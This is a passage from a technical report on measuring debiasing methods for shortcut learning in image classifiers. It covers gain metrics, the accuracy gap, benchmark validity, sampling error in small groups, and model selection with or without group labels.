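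A researcher can report a method's gain over the vanilla training baseline in percentage points, as a share of the baseline's accuracy, or as the share of the baseline's errors that the method removes. The table shows all three for conflicting digits.

| Conflicting ratio | Vanilla errors | LfF errors | Gain in points | Gain relative to vanilla accuracy | Share of vanilla errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
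| 0.5% | 73.0% | 41.0% | +32.0 | +118% | 44% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 25.1% | +30.8 | +70% | 55% |
| 2% | 37.0% | 18.4% | +18.5 | +29% | 50% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 14.6% | +6.0 | +7% | 29% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 10.1% | −2.1 | −2% | −26% |
| Mean | | | +17.0 | +45% | 30% |

All three means are well above zero, so you can't tell from them that LfF does harm at 20%. Measured in points, LfF helps most at 0.5%. Measured by errors removed, it helps most at 1%, but its score at 0.5% varied by 7.6 points between runs, so the order of the lowest ratios is uncertain. The loss at 20% is small in points, but it means a quarter more mistakes.

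A gain in points is easy to interpret because it is the number of additional conflicting images, out of a hundred, that the classifier gets right. But the largest possible gain depends on the accuracy of vanilla training, so a perfect method could gain 73 points at 0.5% and only 8 at 20%. The share of errors removed adjusts for this, though it becomes unstable when vanilla training makes few errors.

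The adjustment matters for ReBias on BFFHQ. Its gain over vanilla training rises from 11% of vanilla errors at 0.5% to 21% at 20%, even though the gain in points falls from 5.7 to 1.5. The scores at 0.5% vary too much between runs to establish a real increase, but they give no reason to think that the relative benefit shrinks.

Dividing by vanilla accuracy has the opposite effect: it magnifies gains where the baseline is poor. One extra percentage point is a relative gain of 3.7% when vanilla training scores 27%, but only 1.1% when it scores 92%. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) summarises its comparison of 19 methods by the percentage change over a baseline network, averaged over datasets. The datasets on which the baseline does worst can dominate such an average.

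### Averaging over conflicting ratios

LfF's mean gain of 17 points also depends on which ratios the researchers happened to test and how much weight each one gets.

| How to average LfF's gain on Colored MNIST | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|
| Only the four ratios up to 5% | 21.8 |
| All five ratios equally | 17.0 |
| Straight lines between the five ratios on a logarithmic scale | 14.3 |
| Only 1%, 5% and 20%, the ratios tested on BAR | 11.6 |
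| Straight lines between the five ratios on an ordinary scale | 5.5 |

The last figure is so low because about three quarters of the range from 0.5% to 20% lies above 5%, where LfF gains little or nothing. Choosing the right weights would require knowing how often each bias strength occurs in practice, and no survey has measured this for image classification. The ratio at which LfF's lead ends is more informative than any of these means. Linear interpolation puts it at roughly 14% to 16%, but nobody tested LfF between 5% and 20%.

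A curve avoids the averaging problem, but a curve of gains alone still leaves out something important. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, varied the correlation in three datasets:

- Morpho-MNIST, where the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the spurious attribute is line thickness
- CheXpert, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and the attribute is the patient's sex
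- a set of retinal scans, where the task is to detect small deposits called drusen and the attribute is an artificial image filter

In the test data, 95% of the samples were bias-conflicting. The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. On the digits, no method gained much over vanilla training until the attribute matched the label in more than 85% of the training data. The best methods gained about 10 points when the match rate was 95% and 25 to 30 points when it was 98%. On the retinal scans, gains reached 40 to 50 points at a 98% match rate. Lee, Lee and colleagues also found that debiasing helps most when bias is strong.

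Müller and Berens plot only the change in AUROC from vanilla training. This gain can grow because the new method performs well under strong bias, or because its performance falls more slowly than that of vanilla training. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, a gain of 40 to 50 points on the retinal scans means that vanilla training had fallen to 60% or lower. Plotting the AUROC of each method separately would show how much of the gain comes from that drop.

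The direction of the trend also varies between methods. An adversarial method, which trains a network to make the spurious attribute unpredictable from its internal representation, had a shrinking advantage on the chest X-rays once the correlation exceeded 90%. Whether this method beats one whose advantage keeps growing could therefore depend on the ratio at which they are compared.

### Why a smaller gap can accompany a worse classifier

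The gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy does not solve these problems, although subtracting one accuracy from the other removes some of the difference in difficulty between datasets. The results on BFFHQ at a 20% conflicting ratio show why. The aligned accuracies in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Gap in points |
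|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 98.0% | 92.9% | 5.1 |
| ReBias | 98.4% | 94.4% | 4.0 |
| LfF | 85.8% | 81.4% | 4.5 |
| DisEnt | 92.8% | 89.3% | 3.4 |
| BiasEnsemble | 88.7% | 90.5% | −1.8 |

Vanilla training has the largest gap of the five methods, yet only ReBias is more accurate than it on either kind of face. LfF's gap is 0.6 points smaller than vanilla training's, but LfF is more than 11 points less accurate on both kinds. The difference in gaps is well within the variation between runs, but even equal gaps would be misleading because they would hide LfF's lower accuracy.

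The gap doesn't measure how accurate a classifier is. A classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero. One that calls every bird a landbird would too, if landbirds make up the same share of aligned images as of conflicting images. SoftCon's near-zero gap on Waterbirds is therefore no evidence against the suspicion that it calls every bird a landbird.

Fairness researchers call the same problem "levelling down". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term for equality achieved partly by lowering performance for the better-performing groups, which does not help the others. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme version on CelebA, where a range of existing fairness methods reduced the difference in true positive rates between men and women but lowered accuracy for both. The methods included oversampling, adversarial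 training and penalties on the difference between groups.

Zietlow and colleagues trace this to networks that fit their training images almost perfectly. Such a network is already about equally accurate for every group in training, so a penalty based on training data has little to correct. The disparity on test images comes from poor generalisation. Anything that makes the network worse overall, such as noise in its updates, can then shrink the disparity by lowering accuracy more for the group with the higher accuracy.

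The gap between groups can also grow while accuracy improves. Zietlow and colleagues added faces made by an image generator to a training set of 10,000 images. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9% for the gender the model classified less accurately, but the difference in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst group's error instead of the difference between groups.

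A smaller gap doesn't show how much progress a method has made, even where some of the progress is real. On the chest X-rays, Müller and Berens report that the score with vanilla training drops from 79% on the original test set to 46% on the mostly conflicting one. With MMD, a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representations of disease and sex, it drops from 74% to 49%. This drop is 8 points smaller, but 5 of those points come from a lower score on the original test set.

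The gap's two components are more useful. Suppose a debiasing method loses $l$ points on aligned samples and gains $g$ points on conflicting ones. It is more accurate overall only if the share of conflicting samples in use exceeds

$$q^*=\frac{l}{l+g}.$$

For LfF on Colored MNIST, the scores and test-set counts published by Lee, Lee and colleagues give these values:

| Conflicting ratio in training | Loss on aligned digits | Gain on conflicting digits | Break-even share $q^*$ |
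|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.4 | 32.0 | 28% |
| 1% | 12.3 | 30.8 | 29% |
| 2% | 7.9 | 18.5 | 30% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 6.0 | 43% |
| 20% | 1.6 | −2.1 | none |

At a training ratio of 1%, LfF gains 31 points on conflicting digits, but its overall accuracy improves only if at least 29% of the digits it is later used on are conflicting. On BFFHQ at the same ratio, LfF loses far more accuracy on aligned faces than it gains on conflicting ones, and the threshold rises to 79%. A user who cares mainly about the worst group might still accept the loss on aligned examples, but conflicting accuracy alone would not show it.

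### When benchmarks disagree about the best method

Averages over datasets are also hard to interpret, because the datasets may not test the same ability. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun examined published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or dim light. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated, although methods differed by similar amounts on both. A method's average over the two therefore doesn't describe its performance on either one.

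Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Vanilla training should have clearly different accuracies in different groups. Otherwise there is no failure to repair.
- Different debiasing methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in nine classes that tend to have typical backgrounds, meets none of the three criteria. Under vanilla training, its group accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, meets only the first two criteria.

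The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark's difficulty depends on how strongly the attribute correlates with the label, how easily the model learns the attribute and how easily it learns the core feature. They combine all three in a statistic $K$, which compares two versions of the same model on the group with the worst test accuracy:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{vanilla}})}.$$

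Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the images and correct labels in that group. $M_{\text{vanilla}}$ is the model after vanilla training, and $M_{\text{reweighted}}$ is the same model trained with each sample weighted by the inverse of its group's size. $K$ is high if discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels much more probable. It is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA. If these values are averages per image in natural logarithms, as seems likely from their size, the probability of the correct label is typically about 4 times as high under the reweighted model as under the vanilla model on Waterbirds, and about 11 times as high on CelebA.

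To check the statistic $K$, Bell and colleagues altered the datasets in ways that should change it predictably. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. It also rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the core feature harder to use, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. In a version of Waterbirds without a correlation, background noise did not lower $K$.

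They also built Citybirds, which has the same birds on urban and rural backgrounds, and found the same $K$ as for Waterbirds. $K$ was only 0.22 for telling animals from plants in photographs from Asia and Europe, a task with a hard-to-detect attribute.

These checks suggest that $K$ describes a benchmark better than the conflicting ratio alone, but the evidence for the third requirement is weaker. Waterbirds and Citybirds rank as the two most valid benchmarks, but each was compared with a near-copy of itself, which may have raised its agreement. Bell and colleagues also say that values of $K$ from an image network and a language model are not comparable, which casts doubt on MultiNLI's failure if the test used differences in $K$ to compare it with image benchmarks.

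To choose a method for a new dataset, they suggest computing its $K$ and using whichever method does best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as new. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO, which has the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, a resampling method with the best average over the valid benchmarks. MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and Dollar Street contains household objects from different parts of the world.

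| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Mean | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

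Bell and colleagues report that the closest benchmark gave the best choice in 5 of 8 cases. One of the five is a tie on NICO++, where both rules choose ReSample. In the other four, the advantage over the next-best choice is between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and the largest is on Waterbirds, whose closest benchmark is a near-copy of it. The loss on MetaShift is 7.7 points. Averaging over valid benchmarks gives a mean accuracy half a point higher than using the closest one. The experiment therefore gives only slight support for choosing by $K$, and the result depends on whether one counts wins or averages accuracies.

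Computing $K$ requires group labels in the training data for the reweighted model and in the test data to find the worst group. Someone who has those labels could compare several candidate methods directly on the new dataset, so $K$ mainly saves the work of training them. Randomly changing some of the labels made $K$ less able to detect the correlation.

The value of $K$ depends on both the dataset and the model. Bell and colleagues got nearly the same ordering of benchmarks when they changed the learning rate or batch size, or used group DRO instead of reweighting. But they used ResNet-50 for every image dataset. A researcher working with CLIP would have to recompute $K$ for every benchmark.

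A low $K$ may also mean that the shortcut does not matter or that reweighting failed to weaken it. The second explanation is plausible for large networks that memorise the conflicting samples. $K$ is negative on NICO++, which means reweighting made the correct labels in the worst group less probable.

### A fair comparison, step by step

A comparison has to report the bias strength and keep other differences from being mistaken for an effect of the method. The following procedure does both, but it requires a lot of computing.

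1. Train every method at the same series of conflicting ratios and publish the whole curve. This prevents a favourable ratio from deciding the result and shows where a lead ends. The series should include a training set without any correlation, like the one on which Kuang and colleagues found that LfF does harm. Each additional ratio means repeating all the training.

2. Keep the size of the training set fixed across ratios. Otherwise a method may appear to benefit from weaker bias when it has only received more data. Size alone can matter a great deal. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), vanilla training on Colored MNIST scored 13 points below a network that saw the digits in grey when both had 500 training images, but only 3 points below with 2,000. In the sweep by Lee, Lee and colleagues, the BAR training set grew by 24% between the lowest and highest ratios.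 The cost of a fixed size is discarded data, since the rarest group limits how large the least biased version can be. Separating the effect of the ratio from that of the number of conflicting samples would take a second sweep.

3. Tune each method afresh at every ratio, with the same network, the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing settings. Vanilla training needs the same treatment, or the new method may win because it had more attention. The rule alone can outweigh the differences between methods. Averaged over the nine methods that Lee, Lee and colleagues tested, conflicting accuracy on Waterbirds at a 0.5% ratio was 33% when they chose models by average validation accuracy, and 52% when they chose by the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy. This is usually the most expensive step, and it requires some validation images with attribute labels. Researchers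 often avoid it by copying scores. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes baseline results from the original papers where it can, which saves computing but also imports each paper's own network, tuning and selection rule.

4. Train reference models at both ends of the scale. Vanilla training shows what happens without debiasing, and the same network trained on balanced data of the same size shows roughly what a successful method could achieve. The share of this difference that a method closes is

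$$\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{vanilla}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{vanilla}}}.$$

Comparing a method with a reference network trained on balanced data separates errors due to the shortcut from errors due to difficult images or too little data. The grey-digit network in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* can serve as this reference because its inputs contain no colour. With 500 images it still got 18% of the test digits wrong, so more than half of vanilla training's 31% error was not due to the shortcut. An adversarial method gained 5.5 points over vanilla training with 500 images and only 1.5 points with 2,000, but these gains closed similar shares of the gap to the grey-digit network, 42% and 50%. The shares are rough because scores varied by 1 to 2.5 points between runs, and they become meaningless as vanilla training approaches the reference. The main difficulty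 is finding enough conflicting samples for a balanced set, which may be impossible in natural data.

A simple rebalanced model is a useful additional baseline when group labels are available. On the mostly conflicting chest X-rays, Müller and Berens obtained 46% AUROC with vanilla training, 84% by drawing rare groups more often, 49% with a penalty on dependence between the internal representations of disease and sex, and 85% with both. Rebalancing accounts for nearly all of the combined method's 39-point gain over vanilla training, so comparing the combined method only with vanilla training would make the penalty look more effective than it is.

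5. Report aligned and conflicting accuracy separately at each ratio, and every group's accuracy if the groups are large enough. This exposes levelling down and overcorrection, and lets readers calculate the average for their own mix of samples. It needs attribute labels for the test set but no further training.

6. Repeat the training and give an interval for each difference between methods. This guards against rankings based on chance, such as LfF's 0.6-point advantage in the gap on BFFHQ. The cost is more runs, and more conflicting test images if there are few.

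Comparing nine methods at five ratios, with 16 trial settings and five final runs for each combination, takes 945 training runs per dataset. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets under several kinds of shift, and still found no method that was always best. With a smaller budget, it is better to drop methods than to skip tuning the vanilla baseline. Three methods at three ratios, with the same tuning and repetition, take 189 runs, which is enough to detect a reversal like LfF's if one of the ratios is 20%.

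## Too few conflicting samples: noisy scores and unreliable tuning

Repeated training runs show how much a score varies with the random start of training, but not how much it depends on the choice of test images, because researchers score every run on the same images. When few of those images are bias-conflicting, the choice of images can cause more error than the random start.

### Sampling error in a small group

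Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 180 conflicting images right. If the images are a random sample, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of images. Here it is 2.2 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, either way. The classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be 86% or 94%.

The rarest group in CelebA's test set is about this size. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, and at the same rate the 19,962 test images would include about 170 of them. Waterbirds has larger groups. If waterbirds are as common in its 5,794 test images as in its training set, about 670 test images show waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 90% on that group has an interval of about 2.3 points either way.

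Many published differences are smaller than this. In the CelebA comparison by Garg and colleagues, five of the nine methods have worst-group accuracies between 84.4% and 89.3%. If blond men are the worst group for all five, the best of these methods classifies about eight more photographs correctly than the worst. Where the comparison gives a margin for these scores, it is 0.9 points, which covers only the variation between training runs.

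When two methods are tested on the same images, some of the chance variation affects both scores, so the difference between them is usually more certain than their separate intervals suggest. The difference depends only on the images where one method is right and the other wrong. Suppose the first method alone is right on 12 of the 180 images, and the second alone on 5. The first leads by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval of about 4.5 points either way, so the lead could still be due to chance. Readers can check this only if researchers publish the number of disagreements.

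### Why worst-group accuracy comes out low

Sampling error also pushes worst-group accuracy down. Take four groups of 200 test images and a classifier whose true accuracy is 90% in each. By chance, some groups will score a little above 90% and others a little below, and the minimum always picks the lowest. For $k$ groups of equal size and accuracy, the expected minimum is roughly

$$p-c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

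where $c_k$ is how far the lowest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution falls below zero on average. For four groups $c_k$ is 1.03, which gives an expected worst-group accuracy of 87.8%. With only 50 images per group it would be about 85.5%. More groups also lower it. The five-class version of Colored MNIST used by Garg and colleagues has 25 groups of about 400 test images, for which the expected minimum is about 87%.

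This error almost disappears when one group is clearly the worst, since chance then rarely changes which group has the minimum. Worst-group accuracy therefore underestimates classifiers that do equally well in every group, but not those that fail badly in one. In the example with four groups of 200, suppose debiasing raises one group from 60% to 90%, matching the other three. The true gain is 30 points, but the measured score rises by only about 28 on average. Conflicting accuracy avoids this problem because it is not based on a group chosen after seeing the results.

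### Tuning with a handful of conflicting images

Benchmark designers can add conflicting images to a test set, but validation images often come from the same biased source as the training data. Researchers use validation images to choose settings and checkpoints (versions of a network saved at different points in training). At a conflicting ratio of 0.5%, 1,000 validation images contain about five conflicting ones, so each one changes conflicting accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

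The table shows the effect on a choice between two settings with true conflicting accuracies of 60% and 40%, assuming that their errors are independent and that ties are broken by a coin toss.

| Conflicting ratio | Conflicting images among 1,000 | Smallest step in conflicting accuracy | Chance of choosing the worse setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 20 points | 27% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 points | 19% |
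| 2% | 20 | 5 points | 10% |
| 5% | 50 | 2 points | 2% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.5 points | below 0.01% |

The reliability of tuning thus depends on the bias strength. A method may do badly at 0.5% partly because the researchers had too little information to choose good settings for it. This problem affects methods with many settings more than those with few.

At a conflicting ratio of 0.5%, the validation sets in the ratio sweep by Lee, Lee and colleagues had only 6 conflicting images for Waterbirds, 10 for BFFHQ and 30 for Colored MNIST. Colored MNIST has 90 conflicting pairs of digit and colour, so at least 60 of them have no images from which to measure validation accuracy. At 20%, the three sets had 240, 400 and 1,000 conflicting images.

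Choosing the best of many settings adds another error, which inflates the winning score. Suppose 16 settings all have a true conflicting accuracy of 50%, and a researcher compares them on 10 conflicting faces. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 77% on average. Its true accuracy is still 50%, the same as the other 15, so the winning score is a poor estimate of its accuracy on new conflicting images.

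A larger validation set would help, but the size needed is often impractical. It takes about 250 conflicting images to measure an accuracy of 80% to within 5 points, and at a ratio of 0.5%, a random sample would need about 50,000 images to contain that many. Moving more conflicting images into validation leaves fewer for training. In the Waterbirds version with a 0.5% ratio, only 24 were left for training.

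### The Align-Conflict score

Average validation accuracy is less noisy, but it hardly reflects the conflicting images. Lee, Lee and colleagues therefore chose models by the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy on the validation set:

$$\text{AC}=\frac{2\,A_{\text{aligned}}\,A_{\text{conflicting}}}{A_{\text{aligned}}+A_{\text{conflicting}}}.$$

The harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy gives more weight to whichever is lower. A model with 99% aligned and 40% conflicting accuracy scores 57%, while one with 90% and 70% scores 79%. Average accuracy on validation data with 0.5% conflicting images would instead favour the first model, by 98.7% to 89.9%. A small change in conflicting accuracy changes the harmonic mean $(A_{\text{aligned}}/A_{\text{conflicting}})^2$ times as much as an equal change in aligned accuracy, or about six times as much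 for the first model.

The table shows conflicting test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the nine methods in the sweep. The first number in each cell comes from choosing by average validation accuracy, and the second from choosing by the Align-Conflict score.

| Ratio | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.3 → 35.2 | 51.1 → 51.3 | 33.3 → 52.1 |
| 1% | 39.5 → 51.1 | 58.3 → 59.8 | 36.1 → 54.8 |
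| 2% | 58.6 → 63.3 | 66.1 → 68.3 | 34.4 → 54.9 |
| 5% | 79.4 → 79.6 | 76.2 → 79.1 | 42.8 → 61.1 |
| 20% | 90.4 → 90.5 | 90.7 → 91.2 | 65.1 → 69.9 |

On BFFHQ, the gain grows from 0.2 points at a 0.5% ratio to 2.9 points at 5%, while the number of conflicting validation faces rises from 10 to 100, as expected if noise limits the score's usefulness. But on Waterbirds, six conflicting validation images were enough for a gain of 19 points. The candidate models probably differed more there, so even a noisy score could be used to separate good ones from bad ones.

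Part of the gain on Waterbirds may not be real progress. A network that labeled every bird a landbird, as SoftCon's may have done, would have an Align-Conflict score of about 77%, while one with 99% aligned and 50% conflicting accuracy would score 66%. Choosing a network by its Align-Conflict score can therefore favor one that has learned nothing about birds, while choosing by average accuracy would rule that network out.

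Someone also has to label every validation image as aligned or conflicting. Lee, Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that it takes far less work than labelling the training set. However, when only 0.5% of images are conflicting, finding one takes an average of 200 labels.

### A study with two validation images per rare group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately tested debiasing methods under these conditions. They argue that earlier studies made tuning look too easy by using validation sets with plenty of images from the rare groups.

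They used four sources of images, each with two classes:

- Squares: synthetic pictures in which the brightness of a small square defines the class and the brightness of the background is the spurious attribute
- CelebA Smiling: faces with an added watermark whose opacity is the spurious attribute
- CelebA Blond: the usual hair colour task
- Camelyon17: tissue images with or without breast cancer, in which the hospital that supplied the image affects its colour

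From each source they built two datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had its usual attribute value, leaving 8 training images and 2 validation images in each of the two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, only one class had a correlated attribute, so there was one rare group of the same size. A ninth dataset, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size naturally correlates with developmental stage.

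Delzer and Bender trained one biased ResNet-18 on each dataset and then applied five methods to correct it. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Group DRO retrains all layers. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) uses an image generator to alter each image until the network changes its prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

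The table gives averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results with correct group labels.

| Method | Unbiased accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest unbiased accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. It also did not depend on the two validation images per rare group, because Delzer and Bender decided when to stop its training by how often the teacher's output confirmed that an altered image had changed class.

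DFR was at a disadvantage on eight of the datasets, where it had only 32 images for retraining. Its inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen, but these all came from the original training set. In most cases the biased network already classified nearly all of them correctly, which left little error to learn from.

For the other four methods, the researchers chose the model with the highest unbiased accuracy on the validation set. In the symmetric version, each rare group has only two validation images, so the result on one of them changes this score by 12.5 points. Even classifying both correctly is compatible with a true accuracy of only 16% for that group. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network had an unbiased accuracy of 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set.

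Delzer and Bender then repeated the corrections with group labels from SpRAy, a technique that clusters heatmaps of the image regions a network relies on. These labels contained errors, yet some results improved. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC's rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, even though only about 3 of the 1,000 labels were wrong. Delzer and Bender think the most likely cause is unreliable model selection with two validation images per rare group. Randomness in training may also have contributed, but their tables don't show how much results vary between repeated runs.

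Some of the test scores are uncertain as well. On symmetric CelebA Blond, DFR lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%, but the rare group had only 165 test images, so the drop is about four images. On Follicles, four of the five methods had the same worst-group accuracy, 66.7%, which is easy to explain with a test set of only about 150 images. The order of closely ranked methods is therefore weak evidence, though the large overall lead of CFKD and RR-ClArC over DFR is unlikely to be due to test noise alone.

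### The dispute over group labels in validation

LfF and JTT need no group labels in training, but if researchers use such labels to choose the settings, the labels still influence which model they end up with. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that group information mattered most for choosing a model and much less during training. They also found that balancing classes or groups, by dropping or reweighting samples, worked as well as the leading methods of the time.

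Researchers who use the labels can reply that every method in a comparison gets the same help. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) takes this position and uses worst-group accuracy to choose every method's checkpoint, including those of methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison more even, but it doesn't show how well LfF would do for someone without such labels. Some methods also benefit more than others, since labels help most when results depend heavily on settings.

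Anyone who has group labels for validation could also train on them. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, JTT uses group labels only for model selection and has worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. DFR uses the labels to retrain the last layer and reaches 92.1% and 86.9%. These figures come from separate papers, so the gaps are approximate. Still, DFR is a more suitable baseline than vanilla training for a method that needs a group-labelled validation set.

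In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort methods by whether they use group labels in training, only to select a model, to fit part of the model on validation data, or not at all. Their own method uses no group labels in its main training stage. It then retrains the last layer of several saved networks on labelled validation data and keeps the network with the highest validation worst-group accuracy. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% on three datasets, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels.

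The order of selection and retraining can matter more than the choice of checkpoint. In one experiment, two versions of the method had worst-group accuracies of 78.9% and 69.0% before their last layers were retrained, and 90.3% and 90.6% afterwards. Selecting before retraining would have relied on a difference that retraining almost eliminated. However, the method ranks the retrained networks on the same validation images it used to retrain them, so the validation scores are probably too high.

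Other researchers try to select models without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy, which needs only ordinary labels. That metric can reveal that a classifier neglects a rare class, but it can miss a shortcut that affects both classes. The invented bird classifier from the beginning of this report gets 30% of waterbirds on land right but about 96% of all waterbirds, because most of them appear on water.

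Garg and colleagues group validation samples by the branch of a decision tree that their model assigns them to, and use the lowest accuracy in any branch as a substitute for worst-group accuracy. They also allow for sampling error. Their method accepts a deeper tree if this score is no more than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

below the best so far, where $p^*$ is the best score and $n_{\text{worst}}$ the number of samples in the worst branch. At a best score of 90%, the tolerance is about 12 points for 25 samples and 3 points for 400. The method reaches worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, both higher than JTT's. It depends on the branches separating aligned from conflicting samples, and Garg and colleagues warn that it may stop too early if the substitute score falls faster than the true one.

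*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) measures more directly how much accuracy drops without group labels for the validation data. On Waterbirds, its method has a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with those labels and 89.3% without them, when it chooses settings by average validation accuracy. But in the standard Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so conflicting images already make up half of the average. Building that set required knowing the backgrounds. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that represent the test distribution.

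As of late 2026, selection without group labels can work nearly as well as selection with them on the standard benchmarks. The CelebA result is the more convincing one because its validation set is not balanced. Even so, if blond men were as common there as in the training set, it would contain about 170 of them. In the study by Delzer and Bender, which had two conflicting images per group, selection was unreliable even with correct labels.

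## Scoring well on conflicting samples while still using the shortcut

Testing on more conflicting images makes the score more precise, but doesn't reveal how the classifier achieved it. A classifier can gain accuracy on these images without getting better at recognising the core feature, by following the spurious attribute in reverse or predicting one class more often. A new last layer can also raise accuracy this way, while the layers below encode the attribute as strongly as before.

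### Using the shortcut in reverse

In a two-class task, the attribute of a conflicting sample indicates the wrong class. A rule that always picks the class opposite to the one the attribute indicates therefore gets every conflicting sample right and every aligned sample wrong. In the bird task, this rule would label every bird on land a waterbird. Its conflicting accuracy would be 100%, its unbiased accuracy 50% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

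Debiasing methods can produce a milder form of this reversal. LfF probably did so on Waterbirds at a 2% conflicting ratio in the sweep by Lee, Lee and colleagues.

The normal model from the discussion of the ideal classifier can turn a method's aligned and conflicting accuracies into two rough estimates:

$$d=\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{aligned}})+\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{conflicting}})\right],\qquad b=\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{aligned}})-\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{conflicting}})\right].$$

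Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. $\Phi(d)$ estimates how accurate the classifier would be if the background had no influence, and $b$ measures that influence. A negative $b$ means the classifier is less likely to predict the class that the background usually appears with. The aligned accuracies in the table follow from the published unbiased and conflicting ones.

| Method and ratio | Aligned | Conflicting | Unbiased | $\Phi(d)$ | $b$ |
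|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 2% | 90.3% | 47.5% | 68.9% | 73% | 0.68 |
| LfF, 2% | 56.5% | 75.7% | 66.1% | 67% | −0.27 |
| BiasEnsemble, 1% | 57.9% | 64.7% | 61.3% | 61% | −0.09 |
| BiasEnsemble, 2% | 91.5% | 29.8% | 60.6% | 66% | 0.95 |

LfF is 28 points ahead of vanilla training on conflicting birds, but by this estimate it is slightly worse at recognising the birds themselves. Its lead could come entirely from the reversed influence of the background. The estimates are rough because they pool two kinds of bird and assume normally distributed scores. Unbiased accuracy can also fail to show how the background affects predictions. In the BiasEnsemble rows, it is almost the same at both ratios, although the background has a slight reversed influence at 1% and a strong ordinary one at 2%.

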